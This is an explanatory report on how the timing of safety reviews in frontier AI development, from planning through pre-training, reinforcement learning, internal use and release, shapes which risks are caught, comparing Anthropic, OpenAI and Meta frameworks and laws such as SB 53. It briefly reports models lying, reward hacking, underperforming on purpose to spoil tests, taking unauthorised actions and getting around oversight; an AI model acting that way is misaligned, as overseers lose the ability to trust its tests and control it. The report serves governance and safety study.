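# How the timing of safety review in AI development changes which risks are caught

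## What is a safety review, and where can it sit in the making of an AI model?

A safety review examines an AI model, or a plan to build one, for risks, and its result should affect whether and how the work continues. A study that could not change anyone's plans may be good research, but it is not a review in this sense. Companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, can hold reviews before they train a model, before their own staff use it, before they release it to the public, or continuously. The timing determines what reviewers can examine and what they can still stop, and therefore which risks they can catch.

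Some reviews are gates, which a project must pass before its next stage may begin. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a gate at release, the point at which a company makes a model available to outsiders. Companies would share their test results, and regulators could eventually use independent tests to decide whether a high-risk model may be released. Other reviews are continuous, with monitoring or repeated testing during the work and rules for when to stop the work. These rules are easy to leave out, and without them the company collects information but has no set point at which it must stop. Gates and continuous review are easy to combine. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the testing organisation METR excerpts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), pairs light tests at set trigger points,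 such as an amount of computing or a change in who has access, with a full assessment before the model reaches the market.

A review is a rubber stamp if it approves nearly everything and would have done so whatever it found. A high approval rate does not prove that a review is a rubber stamp, since teams that expect a strict review may fix their projects beforehand. Outsiders can seldom observe whether a bad finding would have changed the decision.

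Reviews also have to deal with capability surprises, which are abilities that those responsible did not expect when they found them or were harmed by them. The same ability can surprise one company and not another, because the term describes people's expectations as much as the model. Surprises are difficult for reviewers because most tests look for something specific. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the assessments under companies' published safety frameworks focus on whether a model has dangerous capabilities that the company specified in advance.

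### From plan to release, and after

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, divides the making of a model into six stages, from data collection to monitoring after release, and adds that the steps often overlap. A chart in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* also shows arrows going both ways between pre-training, later tuning and evaluation. So "after training" may not be a clear moment, even though "before release" usually is. Staff can be using one version of a model while colleagues are still training the next.

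Development begins with planning, when the company decides the model's size, how much computing power and what data to use, and what the product is for. Reviewers at this stage have a plan, some forecasts and the test results of earlier models. The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers decide which planned training runs need a full assessment. Some set a threshold in floating-point operations, the number of arithmetic steps in a run, and exempt models below it unless they are specialised, for instance in biological sequence data. Others also consider whether the run uses a much more efficient method or belongs to the company's most capable product line. If a team expects a large jump in capability, it may work through possible harms in advance and recommend changes to the training data.

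A company can also pause the whole project here. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced such a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) describes a delay of six weeks or more to the next model's pre-training, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

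Next, staff collect, clean and filter the training data, and they can remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. Reviewers can inspect the data and the filters, but there is still no model to test. MIT's *AI Lifecycle Stages*, an analysis of governance documents, found that the documents mention risks most often at deployment and during operation, not at data collection.

Pre-training, the first and usually longest phase of training, is where the model learns to predict large amounts of data. It takes weeks or months and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During this phase, reviewers have a loss curve, which graphs the model's prediction error as training proceeds but does not show what the model can do with what it has learned. They can also test checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at particular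 moments. A checkpoint from this phase may do badly on a test just because nobody has yet trained it to follow instructions. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers watching instead for departures from the pattern of earlier models, but concedes that nobody can yet reliably translate a benchmark gain into a real-world ability. An unexpectedly low score is also worth investigating, since it can mean that the test is faulty or that the model is underperforming on purpose.

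After pre-training, developers use further training methods to turn the raw model into a useful one. The most important is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and earns a reward for success. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent capability gains had come increasingly from this later training and from extra computing at the time of use, so a review that stopped at the end of pre-training would miss a growing share of what the finished model can do. Reviewers also have much richer evidence at this stage, because checkpoints can now follow instructions and use tools, and the training runs record how the model went about its tasks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), the safety document published with those models, includes a review of such material for lying and for reward hacking, which means scoring well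 by exploiting flaws in a task.

Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on safety evaluations describes two kinds of test that belong at different times around this point. Tests of maximum capability work best once the model can follow instructions and before the company adds safeguards, because they aim to find the upper limit of what the model could do. They depend on elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its full ability. Tests of the safeguards can only be run after the company adds them. Companies therefore keep several versions of one model, including a "helpful-only" version without protections, and readers need to know which version was tested to interpret a result.

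Internal deployment, the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, often comes well before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) puts the usual gap at weeks or months. During this period, reviewers can add usage logs and staff complaints to their test scores, and they can see how the model behaves with real files and permissions. A developer can also require a model to pass a review before internal deployment begins. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) that early signs in training pointed to a very capable model, and that for the first time it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February. The decision about release concerned a different danger and drew on different evidence. Testing revealed a large leap in the model's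 ability to find and exploit software flaws, so the company gave it only to a small number of partners.

Before release, companies may also bring in outside testers. Anthropic has them examine different versions of a model, with and without training against harmful answers. It bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend across earlier checkpoints. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that mostly automated comparisons with older models take days, and that closer tests of particular dangerous skills take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Simulations of a whole attack, with human participants, cost so much that developers may not be able to run them for every model. Someone with authority then decides whether to release the model. Companies make this decision in different ways, and the Forum notes that some may keep the people who decide separate from those who ran the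 tests.

The most evidence about a model comes after release, because many people then use it in ways the company did not plan. Developers also keep changing the model by retraining it, connecting it to new tools and building software that lets it plan and act. The Frontier Model Forum advises repeating the safeguard tests after such changes. A chatbot's refusal to help with a break-in is very little evidence of how the same model will behave when it has a web browser and somebody's password.

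### When a risk becomes visible and when it can do harm

Later reviews nearly always let reviewers see more. But a review is useful for a given risk only between the point when evidence of the risk first exists and the point when the risk can first hurt anyone. For some risks, that period is very short.

| Risk | Where evidence can first appear | When harm can begin |
|---|---|---|
| An amateur uses the model to help make a weapon | Tests of a checkpoint that follows instructions | Wide release |
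| A capable adversary steals the weights | The same tests, plus a check of the company's security | During training, once the weights are worth stealing |
| The model takes actions that nobody authorised | RL records and tests with tools | The first time it has tools, including in a test |
| Users strip the safeguards from a downloadable model | The plan for the model's size and safety training | Release of the weights |

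The Frontier Model Forum makes much the same distinction. Misuse by people with few resources generally requires wide deployment, so a company can address it close to release. Autonomous action, deception and abilities that would be especially dangerous in a sophisticated adversary's hands could matter earlier. Deception can also spoil the tests meant to detect it. METR observes that merely possessing a hazardous model is a risk if security is poor, because the model could be stolen.

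Harm can even begin during the review. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes incidents in which the models were running without their normal cyber safeguards because a test required it. Removing them was reasonable, since a test of maximum capability is of little use with safeguards on, but it meant that the test itself needed containment.

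Many written arguments for AI safety still focus on release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that many safety cases about alignment discuss only deployment, or cover development in little detail. The paper contrasts this with aircraft engines. Engineers test an engine against bird strikes before it enters service, but that test is one step in an argument that also covers how they designed and built it. Focusing on release does little harm when a risk can cause damage only through the public. For theft or unauthorised action, it can mean examining the danger only after people have been exposed to it.

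### A simple model of what a review catches

Three things have to happen for a review to catch a risk. The risk must be visible by then, the reviewers must notice it, and their finding must change the decision. Write *v* for the chance that the risk is visible at the time of the review, *d* for the chance that reviewers notice it if it is visible, and *s* for the chance that the finding changes the decision if they notice it. Then

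chance of a catch = *v* × *d* × *s*

Because the terms multiply, a review fails if any one of them is very low, even if the others are high. For example, excellent testers cannot make a review effective if the company ignores them.

These numbers are invented to show how the model works. Before training, reviewers have only a plan, so *v* is 0.1. The plan is short and they read it closely, so *d* is 0.8. The company has spent little and can easily change course, so *s* is 0.9. The chance of a catch is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072, or about 7%. Before release, reviewers have a finished AI model to test, so *v* rises to 0.7. They also have far more behaviour to search, so *d* falls to 0.6. The launch date is set and the money is spent, so *s* drops to 0.3. The chance of a catch is now 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.126, or about 13%. In this example, the late review has the higher chance of a catch even though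 it is much less able to change decisions.

If the two reviews were independent, the chance that at least one caught the risk would be 1 − (0.928 × 0.874), or about 0.19. Real reviews are not independent. In the worst case, the late review would catch everything the early one does, and the combined chance would be 0.126, the same as for the late review alone. In the best case, the two would have no overlap, and the chance would be 0.198. Assuming independence therefore gives a figure near the optimistic end of the range.

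There are good reasons to expect early and late reviews to overlap. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the tests used to monitor a model during training can be similar or identical to those later used to compare it with older models. Most developers separate their assessors from the people who build the model, which protects the assessors from some pressure, but the same assessors may well run both reviews. They also check for the same list of dangers each time. A flaw in the testing method can affect every result that relies on it. For example, Anthropic acknowledged that, late in its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities.

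Repeating a test has the same problem. Suppose a test has a 60% chance of detecting a visible risk, and a company runs it on ten checkpoints. If the runs were independent, the probability of missing the risk every time would be about one in ten thousand. But if the test misses the risk because it measures the wrong thing, the probability stays at 40% however often the company runs it. This also limits layered protection, such as the combination of safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring that the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes. Layers help to the extent that they fail for different reasons. An early review can still improve a later one if it gives the next reviewers a specific concern to follow up.

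The formula also treats every catch as equally valuable, which is wrong when harm can start early. One repair is to multiply by *w*, the share of the harm that still lies ahead at the time of the review. For misuse that needs wide release, *w* is 1 at both points in the example and the late review keeps its lead. Now suppose, with another invented number, that half the harm from some other risk would come during internal deployment. The review before release then scores 0.5 × 0.126 = 0.063, and the review before training, still at 0.072, comes out ahead. (The formula continues to ignore false alarms and the cost of delay, both of which a company would want to count.)

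After release, *w* depends on whether the company can take the model back. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the developer cannot control those copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore emphasizes analysis before development, when the developer chooses the data, the scale and the amount of safety training, because the developer cannot revise those choices in copies that other people already hold.

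## When do companies' published frameworks and the law require a review?

Most leading AI companies have published a frontier safety framework, a set of rules for assessing and responding to severe risks. METR counted twelve in December 2025, and nine of them specified when or how often the company would test its models. Nine also contained capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards.

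A date, a planned release, a large increase in computing power or a high test score can trigger a review. Scheduled reviews happen even when nobody suspects a problem, but a dangerous model may appear between them. A trigger based on ability targets the risk more directly, but it works only if somebody has already noticed the ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* combine these triggers in different ways.

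| Company | What starts a review | Stages covered | Who decides | What must stop if safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Three to six months passing; release of a much more capable model; a finding that an internal model is much riskier | Release and some internal use | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Development and deployment, but only in certain competitive situations |
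| OpenAI, version 2 | A planned deployment that might cross a threshold; a forecast of severe risk during development | Release, some internal use, some development | Company leadership, advised by a safety group | Deployment at "High"; further development at "Critical" |
| Meta, version 2 | A release; a large increase in computing; new tools or abilities; test scores in development | Planning to release, limited trials, internal use | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Deployment at "High"; further development at "Critical" |

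### Dates, releases and test scores

Anthropic relies most on the calendar. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which describes the dangers its models pose and the safeguards in place. Each report covers every model publicly available on its coverage date, which is at most 30 days before publication. It also covers a model used only by staff if Anthropic has determined, by the time of publication, that the model poses significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. Only two risks count for this purpose: severe misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions in a high-stakes setting, and the automation of research. Internal models that do large-scale research with full autonomy always qualify for inclusion.

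Anthropic does not have to publish a new Risk Report each time it releases a model, but it must publish a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public. It must also publish an analysis of any internal model that it determines to be significantly riskier, and has 30 days to do so.

Those 30 days start when Anthropic determines that a model is unusually risky. If staff begin using a model on 1 March and Anthropic makes that determination on 1 April, the analysis is due on 1 May, after two months of use. Anthropic may well examine the model privately before then, as it did with Mythos Preview, but the 30-day rule only sets a deadline for publishing. In its next Risk Report, Anthropic must also discuss whether its past decisions to use such models internally still seem reasonable. This comes too late to affect those decisions but could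 improve later ones.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide what development or deployment may follow. They then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models create similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve the decision.

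Outside reviewers comment on Anthropic's reports after the executives have made their decision, so a critical comment would have to persuade the executives to reverse it. Anthropic must use outside reviewers when a report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or when the Trust asks for a review. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic says it wants to move towards finishing the outside review before the board considers the report.

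In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier unilateral commitments with a promise to delay its work only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. One is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes that it has a significant lead. Elsewhere it promises to "strongly consider" a pause. The delay that Amodei announced in November 2026 shows that the company is willing to stop voluntarily, but an outsider could not have predicted that delay from the policy.

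Meta starts earlier, when it plans a model, by writing down the abilities it expects and picking a "reference class" of comparable models. During development, staff compare the new model with this class and test it further as its abilities grow. This gives Meta some chance of catching unexpected abilities, because staff will notice if the model outperforms its class, even if nobody planned for it. However, the comparison only works if the tests happen to measure the ability in question.

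Meta's cybersecurity rules use a test score to decide whether a model needs further testing before deployment. Meta first gives the model simple hacking exercises, each with one target and few defences, and measures how often it succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the rate is below 75% in every category, Meta rates the cybersecurity risk "moderate or lower". If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk "high" and holds back deployment until harder, more realistic tests are complete. Anthropic's 30-day rule, by contrast, lets staff keep using an internal model while colleagues write the analysis.

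Meta publishes a full report when it releases a model trained from scratch, or an update that used substantially more computing or gained significant new abilities, for example through new tools. It measures the increase in computing from the last version that had a report, so several small rounds of training can together require a new one. It keeps no such running total for tools. Meta presumes that a model with a minor addition keeps its previous rating, even if the addition makes it somewhat more capable in a dangerous area.

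Meta has two smaller provisions for the period before release. If a model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than those it has tried before, Meta makes a preliminary assessment before testing it on a limited share of users. Meta also promises to assess the risks of internal use "regularly", without giving an interval.

At the "high" level, Meta deploys a model only after safeguards have reduced its risk to moderate. At "critical", it also continues development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". The critical level includes some dangers so new that Meta cannot estimate their likelihood or severity. This is unusual because most thresholds describe an ability that somebody has already imagined.

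Google DeepMind uses the more common type of threshold. In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company derived its thresholds from "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm through misuse, automated research or misalignment. An ability that nobody foresaw would have no threshold of its own. METR compared this version with other companies' frameworks in December 2025, and lists Google DeepMind among the companies with a testing schedule and conditions for halting both deployment and development. It lists xAI as having numerical thresholds and conditions for halting deployment, but does not list it as having a testing schedule or conditions for halting development. Only six of the twelve companies had conditions for halting both in the versions METR compared.

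### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI reviews models mainly when it plans to deploy them. It requires a review of any new or updated deployment that could plausibly cross a capability threshold, unless it has already assessed safeguards for the risks involved. This covers every frontier model it plans to deploy externally, as well as internal-only systems that can act independently and are substantially more capable than earlier ones. Small updates require a review only after someone discovers that they are unexpectedly capable.

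OpenAI first runs automated tests on the model. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reads the results and can ask for closer study, such as trials with human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

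OpenAI's thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two levels in each area. A model at the High level would significantly increase an existing danger of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model at the Critical level would create a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, for example, a High model could automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while a Critical model could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

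OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before deployment for a model with High capability, and suitable security while the company is developing it. A model with Critical capability also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The requirements differ because novices cannot misuse a model until they have access to it, while a model with Critical hacking capability could do damage during training. OpenAI lists its own infrastructure among the possible targets.

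If a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also protect against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. At the High level in self-improvement, OpenAI needs only security controls. At the Critical level in any of the three areas, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

The timing of the tests weakens the Critical rule by making it depend on good forecasts. Every model in scope must take the automated tests before deployment, but during development OpenAI promises to assess a checkpoint only if its forecasts and threat models suggest that severe harm is possible at that stage. If a dangerous ability appears earlier than predicted, the first compulsory test could come after the period in which the model most needed containing.

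OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rule in the summer of 2026. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It kept many Astra training and testing jobs paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, and gave priority to safety work. OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and held back its largest planned RL run. The company was also responding to a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, so it is hard to know how much work the framework alone would have stopped.

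The rule left room for interpretation. OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra under the stricter security requirements while it still described Critical capability as a possibility. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had anticipated a revision before any model reached that level, but on 18 August it still described the revision as future work.

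OpenAI's later documents put more weight on the period before release. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

### What the law adds

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The laws turn some of the companies' voluntary promises into legal duties, but the companies still do most of the reviewing.

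The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires a full assessment before a model reaches the market and lighter tests at trigger points during the model's life. Companies must also define measurable levels of risk for each danger, including at least one that the model has not reached. They therefore have to state in advance what kind of result would change their assessment.

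OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the code and with SB 53. Under the framework, OpenAI updates its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The cause might be further training, a riskier way of using the model or a serious incident. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether an update is due. It can skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if it considers the model similarly safe or safer, or if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

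The exception for an upcoming release saves OpenAI from writing two reports in quick succession. But release dates slip, and people may keep using the older model after the new one comes out. OpenAI also says only that it "may from time to time" run the lighter tests, for instance when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe a model's risks have changed. This wording gives outsiders little to hold the company to.

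Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic abilities. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The law covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's own framework does. OpenAI's compliance document for the law covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, so a risk could require assessment under the law well before it met OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

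SB 53 also requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews risks when it decides to release a model or to use one extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use. OpenAI applies its compliance document to released models, and it also applies the document "in some cases" to internal models, for risks that come from a model getting around oversight. Other internal risks, such as an employee using an unreleased model to plan an attack, seem to fall outside that document, though the *Preparedness Framework* might still cover them.

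The EU code addresses internal use less directly. Its full assessment is due before a model reaches the market, so a company could use a model internally for months with only the lighter tests. Those tests are more useful for catching risks from internal use if the company triggers them by stage of development or by who has access. If it waits for a new release to run them, they won't cover the internal period.

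A further weakness of the law is that both SB 53 and the EU AI Act rely heavily on the amount of computing used in training to select models. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no such threshold. OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before. A computing threshold is easy to check in advance, but a company that trains more efficiently could build a dangerous model without crossing it.

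Two more state laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish frameworks, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The deadline can prompt a quick investigation, but only after something has gone wrong. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. A company may release several models between audits, so they are better suited to checking whether it follows its own rules than to catching a danger in a particular model.

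### Should the February 2026 Risk Report have covered Mythos Preview?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report and put version 3.0 of its policy into effect. It also made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available for internal use that day, after the 24-hour alignment review described earlier. Readers who later found this date in the model's system card asked publicly whether the Risk Report should have covered the model.

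Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) required a Risk Report to cover all models that were publicly deployed when the report was published. The report also had to cover internally deployed models if Anthropic determined that they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Whether a report had to cover an unreleased model therefore depended on whether internal use had begun by publication and what Anthropic had concluded about the model's risks by then.

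The model's progress during training had prompted the 24-hour review, which is some evidence that Anthropic already had reason for concern. But the model had just passed that review, and testing may not yet have revealed how dangerous its hacking skills were. It would be unfair to assume that Anthropic knew in February everything it published later.

Some readers suspected that the company had chosen the date to keep Mythos out of the report. Releasing both on the same day is weak evidence for this, because it left unclear whether the model fell outside the report. A company with that aim could have waited until 25 February, when the model would clearly have fallen outside it.

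Leaving Mythos out probably complied with the rule's wording, because the duty depended on a determination that Anthropic may not yet have made. This dependence is also the rule's main weakness, because the less a company has learned about a new model, the easier it is to leave the model out, even though an unfamiliar model is the most likely to produce a surprise.

Anthropic (2026) does not directly answer the question in its published account of its policy changes. It explains that the April revision clarified two passages that readers had raised, one on the threshold for automated research and one on the company's freedom to pause. Neither concerned which models a Risk Report must cover. In May the company refined its rules for analysing individual models between reports.

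The July version would make a similar case easier to settle. If Anthropic had set a coverage date before 24 February, Mythos would have been outside the report regardless of what time staff received it. A later determination that the model posed significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research would have started the 30-day period. The sharp increase in its hacking ability alone would not have done so, because the rule for internal models covers only those two risks.

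## What can a review before training catch?

Reviewers have no model to test yet, so they depend heavily on forecasts. The planned amount of computing usually gives a good forecast of how well the model will predict text, but forecasts of what the model will be able to do are much less reliable.

### Forecasting loss and forecasting abilities

The good forecasts come from scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's size, data or computing to its loss, the average error in its predictions. A simple one is

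loss = *L* + *a* × *C*⁻ᵇ

Here *C* is the amount of computing and *L* is a floor below which more computing cannot reduce the loss. Researchers estimate *L*, *a* and *b* from small runs, then extend the curve to the planned large run. If *b* were 0.05, ten times the computing would remove about 11% of the loss above the floor. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes accurately predicting the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computing. The curve holds only while the company keeps roughly the same methods and data, so a new method needs new small runs.

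Loss is an average over a huge amount of text, very little of which concerns viruses or breaking into computer networks. A model could therefore become much better at a rare and dangerous skill while its average loss hardly changed. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, but conceded that some abilities remained hard to predict.

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, and they listed many tasks on which scores stayed near chance and then rose sharply. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the scoring method produced many of these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns credit only if all ten are correct. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 0.1%. At 70% per digit it scores 2.8%, and at 90% it scores 35%, so steady improvement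 on each digit looks like a sudden jump in the score.

Both groups had a point that matters for safety. A partly completed network break-in also counts as a failure, so the danger can rise suddenly even if the underlying skill grows steadily. But reviewers who measure the separate steps of an attack in smaller models have some chance of predicting the rise, if they know which steps to measure.

Newer work has improved forecasts of scores on existing tests. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted benchmark scores directly from the training budget. They found that a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy well on several popular tests, as long as the ratio of training text to model size stayed fixed. Such forecasts help a reviewer estimate how a planned model will do on an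 existing test, but they can't reveal an ability that nobody has written a test for.

Reviewers can also estimate a planned model's general ability by extending the trend from earlier models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. These estimates can be wrong if the pace of progress changes. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared and companies put more effort into RL. A straight-line forecast made in early 2024 would therefore have been too low. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined.

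The best score departed from its trend again in late 2026. Epoch AI estimated in September that it had been rising about 14 points a year. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 in November 2025, so a reviewer extending the trend from there would have expected about 168 a year later. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, and Epoch AI soon reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The six-point gap equals about five months of progress at the earlier rate. This calculation is rough because Gemini 3 Pro may itself have been above or below the trend.

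Anthropic had a miss of similar size with Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 5.8 points above the trend of the company's earlier models on its own version of the index. The later Claude Opus 4.7 was within about a point of that trend. A careful reviewer might therefore plan safeguards for a model that arrives half a year ahead of the trend. But even with a perfect forecast of the index, Anthropic would not have known that Mythos Preview's gains would include finding and exploiting software flaws.

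### Does the amount of computing identify the runs to review?

A computing threshold is easy to check in advance, but figures from Anthropic show that it is a poor way to identify the models that need a review. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A review that began only at California's threshold of 10^26 would have skipped some of the most capable models in the world. Anthropic's own policy covered them, but a less careful company might do only what the threshold required.

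A fixed threshold also goes out of date quickly. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, if a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, training an equally capable one would take less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover many small models that pose little danger.

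Kaplan also notes that public estimates of the computing used for Claude models have typically been too high, so outsiders would need the company's records to enforce a threshold. Still, he calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. An unusually large training run is a good reason to hold a review, but a review shouldn't be skipped just because a run is small.

### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

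Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is closer to what the model has learned. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use the results to inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026).

Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to each token that might come next. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and lower values of both are better. If a model always gave the right token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69 and its perplexity would be 2, meaning it was as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity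 as a way to limit AI development*, reports that GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and that OpenAI has since gone below 0.8, where Pachocki says "transformative capabilities" emerged in cybersecurity and mathematics.

Pachocki expects more such abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. "I don't know what those capabilities will be," he writes, adding that developers may not be testing for them yet. He proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would not cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Because scaling laws predict loss well, a company could tell from its plan whether a run was likely to cross a limit, and hold the review before paying for the run. A test of hacking skill can't be used this early because it needs an existing model. Pachocki, like Meta in its critical level, treats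 unknown dangers as a reason for caution.

However, loss measures only pre-training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Kaplan's article, lists these figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
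| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 15.5 points, about a year of progress. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A perplexity trigger would not have fired during most of the company's progress in that period.

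Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among open-weight reasoning models with equal perplexity, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If companies like OpenAI followed the same pattern, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

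Companies also can't compare their scores directly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one company's software divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,200, the losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to agree on which text to use.

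A developer could also make its loss worse on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, which would make it bad at predicting ordinary text. They think a perplexity limit would be good but weaker than other ways of slowing development, though harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pre-training would push companies to rely more on RL, which he considers the riskier phase for misalignment.

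These objections count much more against using perplexity as the only limit than against using it as one of several triggers. A forecast of unusually low loss would be a sensible reason to review a plan more closely, as long as reviewers also looked at how much RL would follow.

### Reviewing the training material

Filtering can miss training data that looks harmless but does damage. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data could pass a safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

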